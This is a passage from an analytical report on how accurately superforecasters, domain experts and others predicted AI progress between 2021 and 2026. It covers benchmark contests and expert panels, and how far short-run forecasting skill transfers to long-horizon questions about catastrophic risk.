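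A larger sample of the same kind of expert would still be affected by selection. About 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working directly on existential risk in the previous year, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. People who do that work presumably expected AI to be important before the tournament began. About half of the experts also dropped out before the end, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters, and the experts who stayed may have been the most committed to the subject.

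The label "expert" in the XPT therefore stands for at least two things: knowledge of a subject and concern about existential risk. The AI results favour people who had both. Finding out which one helped would require comparing AI specialists who work on existential risk with those who don't, but the XPT had only five to nine specialists per question, which is too few for that comparison.

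## Repeated contests and expert panels, 2021 to 2026

Contests from other years can help show whether the XPT's forecasters habitually underrate AI or were unlucky once. Forecasters who were merely unlucky should be too high about as often as too low the next time, while those with a lasting bias should mostly be too low again.

Each year's contest is only partly an independent test of forecasters, because the same trend in AI can affect the results of several contests. The most useful contests open after forecasters have had a chance to adjust for the last surprising result.

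### Steinhardt's contests

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley set up a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Contestants predicted what the best AI scores on four benchmarks would be as of 30 June each year from 2022 to 2025. The benchmarks were MATH, MMLU, a test of understanding short videos, and a test of robustness, meaning how well AI recognises images that someone has altered to fool it.

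For June 2022, the contestants predicted a score of 12.7% on MATH, and AI reached 50.3%. They predicted 57.1% on MMLU, and AI reached about 68%. These two large errors were both about language models, and both results were in the far tails of the contestants' forecasts. AI did somewhat better than they expected on videos and somewhat worse on robustness.

The MATH record came from Minerva, which Google announced on the day the question resolved. If Google had announced it a day later, the record would have stayed near 7%, and the contestants would have looked slightly too optimistic. Minerva's score would still have been a large surprise. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good track record, about $2,500 to forecast the MATH score for 2026. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

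Hypermind's software also limited how wide a forecast could be, which made some results look more surprising than they should have. Eli Lifland, one of the contestants, estimated a 40% chance that wider limits would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% range, and a 90% chance that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile.

In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. This time the MATH result was at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result at his 66th, which is about as good as anyone could expect on two questions. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better. The Hypermind crowd's range now included the MATH result, but the MMLU result was again far outside it. Steinhardt had warned that Hypermind's MMLU median of 72.5% looked too low, because he estimated combining two existing methods would give about 74%.

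The XPT superforecasters were forecasting in the same months but raised their forecasts too little. Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd did well with much the same public information, which makes it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the progress of 2023. But they did well on only two related questions, and either Steinhardt or the crowd could have been lucky.

### The AI Digest survey

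Around the end of 2024, a website called AI Digest asked its readers to forecast AI progress in 2025, and 421 people answered. Epoch AI analysed the results in a post written with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. These were the forecasts for five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Record around the time of the survey | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
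| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

On RE-Bench, human experts set the standard for a score of 1. The other scores are percentages of tasks solved.

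The forecasters were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. Their medians implied large changes, with scores rising by more than half on four of the five. Their worst miss was on Cybench, where some hadn't extended the existing trend. Many also thought AI companies would avoid reporting high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny, which was a mistake about the companies rather than the technology.

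Many people answered the survey before its reference figures included o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%. Some forecasts were therefore based on old records, so the accuracy of the FrontierMath median reflects a little more skill, or a little more luck, than if all of them had used the new one.

The forecasters did worse outside the benchmarks. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic alone were at about $6.4 billion. If the forecasters had applied the same growth rate to that figure, their median would have been about $22 billion. The rest of the error came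 from underestimating growth. Revenue grew about 4.8-fold in 2025, while many forecasters were extrapolating a doubling or tripling.

By contrast, they overestimated public concern about technology. The median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

The survey's forecasters also estimated how likely OpenAI was to raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. Their median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score of these medians is 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% each time would have scored. But one company made all three decisions, so these results are weak evidence about the forecasters' judgment of risk.

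These forecasters were far from typical, as half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Their good benchmark forecasts therefore show that a group expecting fast progress could foresee most of the progress in a fast year, but not that the XPT's superforecasters had corrected themselves.

However, those who expected such machines by 2030 were slightly less accurate than those who expected them later, by a margin that chance could explain. People with shorter timelines did forecast higher FrontierMath scores, but a benchmark result can't settle disagreements about how closely such scores relate to replacing human workers. A person can expect high scores soon and still think they have little to do with it. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, co-founder of the company Mechanize, whose timelines are several decades long partly for this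 reason.

A single miss can be weak evidence that a forecaster is unreliable. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast for the cost of training AI was far too high, but she came third of the 421 participants in this survey.

### What the LEAP panel expected

The Forecasting Research Institute started a more systematic record in 2025 with LEAP, a monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and the public (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The second survey had 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers, a broader group than the experts in the XPT.

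Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, compared many of its forecasts with events up to October 2026. Combined with the institute's own reports, his comparison gives this picture:

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026 | 14% (expert median) | At least 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Longest task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 hours (superforecasters) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
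| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks assisted by AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most panelists) | 5.7% |

Todd was more optimistic about AI's progress on FrontierMath than most panelists. He forecast a score of 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030, but AI had reached about 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

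This miss is harder to excuse because the AI Digest forecasters had predicted the progress almost exactly, months earlier and with less information. Their median for the end of 2025 was 40%, while most LEAP panelists expected a lower score than that even for the end of 2026.

Todd notes that most of the forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

### A few hard problems

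According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard programming problems to reach 33% only by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached that score almost at once, so the forecast appears to have been off by five years.

However, the test was very small. A reader pointed out that the hard set had 15 problems and that the top four models had each solved one when the survey opened. The expert median of 14% for 2026 therefore equals two problems, and GPT-5.2's 33% equals five. If a model has a one-in-three chance of solving each of 15 independent problems, luck typically moves its score by about 12 percentage points either way. The four earlier models had together solved three different problems, so the new model added only two to the total.

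Luck also tends to raise the result on this question, because it resolves on the best score of any model and ignores lower ones. A careful forecaster should have allowed for this, but the jump from one problem to five is still weaker evidence about AI than it appears. Todd gives a score of 53% by the end of 2025, which would be eight problems out of 15. The institute's figure is different, possibly because the set of problems changes over time.

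A quarter of the panel's superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030, so some foresaw much of this progress even though the group's median forecast did not reflect it. The institute has said it hopes to identify the most accurate panelists on such questions and find out what else they believe. That would be a better test than comparing medians, as long as the outcomes don't all depend on a single surprise.

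### Expecting the trend to slow down

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks that AI can complete. It times human experts on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds a model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds a given share of the time. METR's plot showed the time horizon doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

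The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts of the 80% time horizon. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours. The superforecasters' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.5 hours, which implies a doubling time of about seven months. Doubling every four months would have given about 6.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

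The panel also forecast when the horizon would reach eight hours. The superforecasters' median was 2028, the experts' was 2030 and the public's was 2037. Together with the groups' forecasts for the end of 2026, these dates imply that the doubling time would lengthen to about 20 months on the superforecasters' forecasts and 39 months on the experts'.

This looks like the pattern in the XPT's compute questions, where forecasters expected fast trends to flatten out. The calculation has two weaknesses. The medians on the two questions may come from different people, and a date forecast also has to allow for problems with the measurement itself. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure. But measurement problems would have to be severe to explain a doubling time of 39 months.

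### The Millennium Prize problems

The Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven famous unsolved problems in 2000 and offered a million dollars for solving each. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked experts for the chance that AI would solve one of them or substantially help to solve one. The median forecast was 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025).

In September 2026, OpenAI solved one of the problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model, Claude, had proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. Kai Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines long in Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematical arguments. Independent mathematicians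 used several checking programs to confirm that every step was valid.

The 10% forecast shouldn't count as a bad miss, because the question follows the Clay Institute's rules. Under these, a solution must appear in a suitable publication, wait at least two years and gain general acceptance among mathematicians, which a proof from 2026 can't do by the end of 2027. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on LEAP, gave only 2% for 2027 because of the two-year wait, as he explained in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He gave 40% for 2030, about twice the median of either group.

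So the 2027 question will almost certainly resolve "no", and the most pessimistic forecasters will score best. A tenth of the experts gave it at least 44.5%. If it does resolve "no", someone who said 44.5% will get a Brier score of 0.198, and Mayland will get 0.0004. The experts in that top tenth may have understood AI's prospects in mathematics better than their colleagues but missed a detail in the rules. Todd calls his own 7% for December 2027 "woefully off", but it will score very well if he was answering LEAP's question.

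The median forecasts for 2030 were about 20% for both superforecasters and experts. These are more informative because there is time for the 2026 proofs to qualify, but many panelists who gave low figures were thinking of the prize rules. The only earlier solution, to the Poincaré conjecture, was awarded the prize after more than seven years. Other panelists argued that such problems needed deep new concepts that language models couldn't produce. The 2026 proofs count against that argument, whether or not they win the prize.

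LEAP returned to the subject in its thirteenth survey, after the Navier–Stokes result. Kai Williams reports that superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. Before September, mathematicians had solved one of the seven in about 26 years, or roughly 1% per quarter. The forecast was therefore a large upward revision from the historical rate, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis still followed. If the question counts a computer-checked proof as a solution, the result favours a forecaster who said 30% over one who said 10% by a factor of three.

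That is one event, and it surprised many others too. Prediction markets gave it low odds, and the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Months before the AI proof, Alessandro Maria Masullo had privately shared a rival 900-page draft, written without AI, which mathematicians are still checking. A forecaster who had seen that draft could have given a high probability without expecting anything of AI.

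### Did the superforecasters catch up?

The gap between experts and superforecasters in the XPT has mostly disappeared in LEAP. The two groups gave nearly the same medians for the 2030 Millennium question and for the time horizon at the end of 2026. Superforecasters expected faster progress on the eight-hour horizon than experts did. They also expected AI that outperforms most professionals at non-physical work slightly sooner, with a median of 2047 compared with 2050, assuming that it arrives before 2100. In the XPT, which defined advanced AI differently, their median was 14 years later than the experts'.

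The gap between superforecasters and experts may have closed because the superforecasters learned from their mistakes. It could also have closed without any superforecaster changing her mind, because the two studies surveyed different groups of experts. Many of the XPT's experts worked on existential risk, while LEAP's are a broader group.

Asking the same people at different times avoids this problem. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, with credit cards at 7 and electricity at 8. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which closed roughly half the gap between the groups. Most people changed their answers little, however, and 11% lowered theirs by more than a point.

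This shows that the forecasts moved in the direction events had pointed, which doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. A better check is a question on which superforecasters expected faster progress than the other groups did. In LEAP's fifth survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters' level on ForecastBench by 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). Superforecasters were probably something like the domain experts on this question, because they know forecasting.

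According to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), the institute had announced by July 2026 that AI was probably level with skilled forecasters on the test, meaning that the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. AI hadn't yet clearly beaten them, but progress seems to have been at least as fast as the most optimistic group expected, so none of the three groups seems to have overestimated it.

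Todd also describes correcting two mistakes. In early 2025, he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued. He had also treated a rise in a benchmark score from 10% to 12% as comparable to one from 2% to 4%, when the same rate of progress would take the score from 10% to 20%. This second mistake is easy to fix because it's an error in arithmetic and doesn't depend on knowing the future. He says that he had fixed both by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate.

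### Company leaders and AI researchers

Todd judges that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most over the 18 months to October 2026. AI experts did somewhat better but still underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate it. As a rule of thumb, he suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

The ranking of superforecasters below experts fits the XPT better than it fits LEAP, where the medians were often almost equal. The ranking also covers one short period of fast progress, and company leaders nearly always predict fast progress. They resemble the gambler in Paleka and colleagues' example who happened to guess right, except that they know about models they haven't released and their decisions affect how fast AI improves. Their success is a reason to listen to them about next year's models, but a much weaker reason to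 trust their judgment on subjects where they have no inside information.

Even very bullish forecasts could be too low. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances extremely fast, projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year that month. But events overall have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, so most of its other forecasts were somewhat too high.

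AI researchers have also been surprised, at least in mathematics. Todd cites an AI Impacts survey from December 2024 of more than 1,000 people who had published at leading conferences. Their median date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium problem, was about 2054, but it happened less than two years after the survey.

AI researchers had done better in an earlier survey, in which 352 of them predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* concludes that they were about right overall, although media reports called ChatGPT shocking six years after the survey. If AI researchers consistently underestimated progress, that survey should have shown it. But an overall verdict on 32 milestones can hide large errors in both directions, and the mathematics question stands out partly because AI has already answered it.

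### How many surprises

The records from 2021 to 2026 contain perhaps three separate surprises about what AI can do. The first was Minerva's jump on MATH in 2022. The second was GPT-4, although Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd came close to foreseeing its results. The third was the faster progress since 2024, which caused LEAP's misses on programming, mathematics and the length of tasks. The growth in revenue could count as a fourth, but better models presumably caused much of it.

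Counting the mathematical results of 2026 separately would be a mistake, because they came from two companies with similar methods, and once the first few had appeared, more were likely. OpenAI announced its first solution to a fairly famous problem in May, solved Navier–Stokes in September and released 706 results together in October. The Riemann proof followed in November.

The third surprise also has a recognisable cause. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, works best when a computer can check the answer, as it can for FrontierMath, programming problems and proofs in Lean. Models have advanced less on tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Questions about tasks that need judgment would be closer to an independent test of forecasters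 than questions about another mathematics benchmark.

Progress may have sped up again. METR estimated that scores on a benchmark index used by Anthropic had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, though it was unsure why (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). One long acceleration would make sensible forecasters look biased for years, because anyone who extended the latest trend would forecast too low each time.

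Comparing forecasts with the trend that was visible when people made them helps to separate the two explanations. Forecasters who extended the trend and were still too low missed an acceleration, while those who expected less than the trend made an error of judgment. The AI Digest forecast of revenue belongs mostly in the first group, since tripling every year would already have been remarkable growth. LEAP's forecasts of the time horizon belong in the second, as do the XPT's forecasts of training costs and some of the reasoning about Cybench. Todd's forecasts were in between. So acceleration explains part of the pattern, but forecasters also tend to expect that fast progress in AI will soon slow down.

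The size of the correction depends on how independent the periods are. Suppose the standard deviation of lasting bias among groups of forecasters is half that of the luck in one period. The shrinkage formula then gives the results of one period a weight of 20%, however many questions they include. The results of two periods get a weight of 33% if the periods are independent, and 25% if their surprises have a correlation of 0.5.

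Superforecasters as a group have two periods on record, the XPT and LEAP. If results typically fell at the 90th percentile of their forecasts in both, and this record gets a weight of 25%, the best guess is that future AI results will typically fall at about the 63rd percentile of their forecasts. It would be the 60th with only the XPT, and the 67th with two fully independent periods. The second period therefore only slightly strengthens the case for raising their near-term AI forecasts.

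This calculation treats the bias as fixed, but the superforecasters' revisions since 2025 suggest it's shrinking. Their earlier errors should count for less against a forecast they make today than against one they made in October 2022. Some of the bias evidently remained in spring 2026, when they expected the growth of AI's time horizon to slow to a fraction of its recent pace.

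## Studies of whether skill lasts and carries over to long horizons

Between 2022 and 2026, the superforecasters only partly corrected their tendency to underestimate AI progress, so readers should adjust for it when using their forecasts of next year's benchmark scores. Their extinction estimates concern a different kind of event, decades away. How much the benchmark results count against those estimates depends on transfer, meaning how much of what we learn about a forecaster from one kind of question applies to another. Researchers have often measured transfer between similar questions a few months apart, but hardly ever over decades.

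### From one season to the next

The best evidence that forecasting skill lasts comes from the Good Judgment Project. Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book *Superforecasting* (2015) reports a correlation of about 0.65 between people's accuracy in one year and the next. About 30% of the superforecasters fell out of the top 2% each year, compared with the roughly 98% who would have if the ranking had been pure luck.

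Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, compared adjacent seasons of the same tournament. They took 990 cases in which someone was active in both seasons and looked for the best predictor of accuracy in the later one:

| Predictor | Average correlation with accuracy in the later season |
|---|---|
| Accuracy in the earlier season | 0.70 |
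| Making small updates instead of large ones | 0.57 |
| Quality of written reasoning, as scored by an AI model | 0.55 |
| Number of forecasts per question | 0.52 |
| Length of written explanations | 0.30 |

Past accuracy was the best predictor of later accuracy in all three pairs of seasons. With a correlation of 0.70, a forecaster who finished one standard deviation above average could expect to finish about 0.7 standard deviations above average the next season.

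Part of that correlation reflects who kept participating. The researchers multiplied each person's score by the share of the season's questions she had answered, so someone who answered few questions every year got a score near zero every year. Superforecasters also worked under much the same conditions from year to year, in teams with other superforecasters and on the same sort of question, so the correlation reflects their surroundings as well as the people themselves.

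Lasting skill is still hard to see in a single forecast. Karvetski and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.13 between a forecaster's past accuracy and how far an individual forecast beat the crowd's.

The scores on written reasoning came from an AI model that checked 55,463 explanations for sixty patterns, such as extreme confidence or the use of past frequencies. The scores were better at flagging poor forecasters than at picking out the best. Human readers were worse judges of the explanations. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with a measure of length, although length had almost no relation to the forecast's accuracy. The XPT paid prizes for comments that teammates found useful, so it may have rewarded length. Its participants also left five million words of explanation, which researchers could score in the same way as the 55,463 without waiting for any question to resolve.

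### Tests that take minutes

Short reasoning tests might also identify good forecasters who have no track record. In *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024) gave 170 people recruited on Facebook tests that yielded 20 scores and 15 forecasting questions about economics, politics and entertainment. The correlation between test performance and forecasting accuracy was 0.71. About eight months later, they repeated the study with 1,194 people and 36 questions, and the correlation was 0.67, even when they scored the new participants with a model fitted only to the first group.

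The full set of tests took about 103 minutes. Scores on a 17-minute selection still had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy in the first study. Tests of cognitive reflection and denominator neglect were among the most useful for their length. Cognitive reflection tests use questions whose obvious answer is wrong. Denominator neglect is the tendency to prefer nine chances in 100 to one in ten because nine is more than one.

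These correlations are high, but they come from the general public, among whom ability varies a lot. The tests gave much less information about people at the top of the range, where the XPT's participants presumably are. If test scores vary half as much among superforecasters as among the public, a correlation of 0.67 would fall to about 0.41. The forecasting questions were also short-run and covered quantities with a published history, so the studies don't show that people who avoid denominator neglect are better at judging events without precedent.

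### Cooke's seed questions

Engineers and risk analysts often need experts to estimate things nobody can measure yet, such as how a dam or a volcano will behave. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the classical model to decide how much weight to give each expert. The analyst first asks each expert roughly ten "seed" questions, whose answers the analyst knows or soon will, and then asks the target questions. Experts' answers to the seed questions determine their weight on the target questions. People do something similar when they use forecasts about AI benchmarks to weigh the forecasters' estimates of extinction risk.

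For each seed question, an expert states her 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. These divide the possible answers into four intervals, and if she is calibrated, the truth should fall in them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Write pᵢ for these expected shares and sᵢ for the shares that occurred. The mismatch is:

I = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

It's zero when the shares match exactly. For N independent questions, 2N × I approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom if the expert is calibrated. Her calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck. Here are three possible results with ten seed questions:

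| Answers falling in each of the four intervals | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 |
| 0, 3, 3, 4 | 0.008 |

An expert's weight is her calibration score multiplied by a measure of how narrow her ranges are. Experts whose calibration scores fall below a cut-off get no weight. Calibration usually affects the weight most, because scores can differ between experts by a factor of about 100, as they do between the first and last rows.

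The score treats the seed questions as independent. The last expert in the table had four answers above her 95th percentile and scored 0.008. But if a common surprise gives her errors a correlation of 0.3, her ten questions count as only 2.7 independent ones. Using 2.7 instead of ten in the formula raises her score to about 0.36 and reduces a colleague's advantage over her from a hundredfold to about twofold.

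Cooke's score also distinguishes poorly between forecasters when there are very few questions. On the XPT's four AI questions, all the outcomes fell between the experts' 50th and 95th percentiles, if the published probabilities are chances of AI doing at least as well as it did. Three outcomes fell in the same range for the superforecasters, and the fourth was above their 95th percentile. If the questions are treated as independent, the calibration score is about 0.10 for the superforecasters and about 0.09 for the experts. The score can't distinguish the two groups because it ignores where in an interval an outcome falls, and the experts' lead on these questions comes from those positions.

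Researchers have disputed whether the weights help on new questions. In 2008 the decision analyst Robert Clemen left out one seed question at a time, calculated the weights from the others, and found no clear advantage over treating all experts equally. Cooke objected that this test is biased against his method, because leaving out a question that an expert got badly wrong raises her weight in predicting that same question. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke split the seed questions of 33 studies in many ways, each time calculating weights from 80% of the questions and testing them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about one time in 1,000 if the methods were equally good. The performance-weighted estimates were much more precise but somewhat less well calibrated.

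That is decent evidence of transfer from some seed questions to others, but it doesn't show transfer to the targets, because most targets never get an answer. Supporters of the method reply that a good analyst picks seeds from the same field as the targets that call for the same kind of judgment. Critics point out that seed questions need known answers, while people consult experts about the targets because data are missing. An expert might know her field's measurements very well and still be poor at reasoning beyond them.

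The gap between seed questions and target questions is unusually wide for AI. An analyst studying reactor valves can write seed questions about reactor valves, but no question that resolves within three years closely resembles one about human extinction. The answers also differ in form, since an extinction estimate is a single small probability, whereas Cooke's score tests the width of people's ranges.

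### Forecasts up to 25 years ahead

The only direct way to test whether skill transfers to long horizons is to find old forecasts and check them. Luke Muehlhauser did this in Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* and concluded that we can learn very little from the historical record. Some old forecasts are clear enough to score, such as one from 1972 that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. Many others are too vague, such as one from 1964 that "general immunization against bacterial and viral diseases" would be available in 2000. Forecasters also rarely stated probabilities, so nobody can tell their bold guesses from their confident predictions. And there was usually no simple rule to compare the forecasts with, so a good record might only mean that the questions were easy.

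Muehlhauser thought Tetlock's research came closest to avoiding these problems, and some of its 25-year forecasts have since reached their end dates. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 states or other actors would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast whether 40 borders would change or regions secede. The study compared well-educated generalists with specialists, defined as people for whom the topic was central to their professional work.

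These are the average Brier scores, where lower is better. "Base rate" is a rule that always forecasts the share of cases that turned out to change, which nobody could have known in advance:

| Years ahead | Nuclear weapons: specialists | Generalists | Base rate | Borders: specialists | Generalists | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
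| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The specialists on nuclear weapons forecast well even 25 years ahead. On average, they gave a 72% chance to the states that became nuclear powers in that time and 9% to those that didn't. The generalists gave 52% and 13%. Specialists on borders and secession had no advantage over generalists at any horizon.

Accuracy fell as the horizon lengthened, but some skill remained at 25 years. On nuclear weapons, the specialists' error was about a third of the error from predicting the base rate at 10 years and half at 25. On borders, both kinds of forecaster had about two-thirds of the base-rate error at 10 years and nearly nine-tenths at 25.

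So long-range skill can exist, despite some sceptics' denials, but the study provides little evidence of how common it is. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status, and these three cases aren't independent, because India and Pakistan tested weapons within weeks of each other in 1998. The main comparison between specialists and generalists has 126 data points, but it counts each state at three horizons, often in both years, and most of the states never came close to building a bomb. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that forecasters spent about a minute on each state and could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of all their answers were zero. They also acknowledge choosing slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance.

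One study extended the trend in accuracy to 100 years and found that specialists on nuclear weapons would still beat someone who always answers 50%. That baseline is very easy to beat when events are rare. If 12% of states change status, always answering 12% gives a Brier score of about 0.11, while always answering 50% gives 0.25.

### What the nuclear-war forecasts show about catastrophe

In 1997 the forecasters also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. No other part of the study is as close to the XPT's questions about extinction:

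| Years ahead | Specialists on nuclear weapons | Generalists |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 13% |
| 25 | 11% | 18% |
| 50 | 29% | 30% |
| 100 | 40% | 42% |

The specialists gave lower estimates of the chance of war over the first 25 years, and they scored better because no war occurred. But the groups' estimates for 50 years were nearly the same, so their records don't help in choosing between their estimates for 2097.

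The specialists' better scores are also less informative than they look, because when an event doesn't happen, the people who gave it the lowest probability automatically score best. Tetlock and colleagues recalculated the scores as if a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, and the specialists then did worse than the generalists, especially on the log score. The researchers point out that a single catastrophe can overturn the reputation of any expert who thought it less likely than others did.

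The forecasts of war had almost no correlation with the forecasts of how far nuclear weapons would spread. But people who thought nuclear deterrence was fragile gave much higher chances of war, with a correlation of 0.77 for the 100-year question. If that is typical, estimates of catastrophe come mainly from a person's broad view of how the world works, and only a little from the judgments that shorter questions can test. The same could easily be true of estimates of extinction from AI. One survey of 34 people isn't enough to establish this, but it is a reason to expect that skill at forecasting AI benchmarks carries over only weakly to forecasting extinction.

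### How accuracy falls with horizon

Forecasting platforms have far more data, though mostly over shorter periods. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, notes that there is little public record of scored forecasts made more than about a year ahead. *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, by niplav, analysed forecasts from Metaculus and from PredictionBook, a site where people record predictions. On both sites, forecasts on a given question became more accurate as its resolution approached. But questions that took longer to resolve were not clearly harder on Metaculus and were no harder on PredictionBook.

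The likely reason is that people choose what to ask. They may pick slow-changing subjects for questions ten years ahead and subjects in doubt for questions about next week. Raw accuracy at different horizons is therefore weak evidence of how skill decays. Comparing earlier and later forecasts on the same question reduces this problem, but it measures how much news helps as the date approaches. The XPT's participants couldn't use any news after October 2022.

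Skilled people seem able to forecast somewhat further ahead. In the Good Judgment Project, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead. If skill let people forecast three times as far ahead with the same accuracy, however long the horizon, it would be very valuable for questions about 2100. No one has data to check whether it does, and 300 days is about 1% of the time until 2100.

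*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away and calls extending track records to long-horizon questions an open problem. More such tournaments would better measure short-run skill, but not whether it carries over to long horizons.

Simulations could supply some of the evidence. Tetlock and colleagues suggest testing forecasters on simulated wars or markets, where researchers can run history many times and observe the true probabilities. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes a Forecasting Research Institute project that tests AI forecasters on the strategy game Freeciv. Researchers can reload a saved game and change one thing to see what would have happened otherwise. AI forecasters already match or beat the best people on ordinary questions. But when the institute tested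 older systems about a year earlier on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else happens first, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. So skill can fail to carry over even when only the form of the question changes, though newer systems and people may not have the same difficulty.

### Short-run accuracy and beliefs about risk in the XPT

The Forecasting Research Institute divided the XPT's participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and compared the groups' median estimates of various risks by 2100. It also found that the correlation between accuracy and each risk estimate was close to zero and not statistically significant.

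It would be easy to read this as proof that good and bad forecasters hold the same views about extinction. But luck in the accuracy scores weakens any correlation with them. If beliefs about risk are measured without error, the rule is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of the variation in accuracy scores that reflects skill)

Suppose skill accounts for 30% of the variation in scores. The shrinkage formula gives about that share for 38 independent questions when the spread due to luck on one question is ten times the spread of skill. A true correlation of 0.4 between skill and beliefs about risk would then appear as 0.4 × √0.3, or about 0.22.

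A correlation of 0.22 would reach the usual threshold for significance about 82% of the time with all 169 participants, but only about half the time with the 80 experts alone. A true correlation of 0.2 would appear as 0.11, which would reach that threshold only about 30% of the time even with all the participants. So the XPT's result is evidence against a strong link, but a modest one could easily exist.

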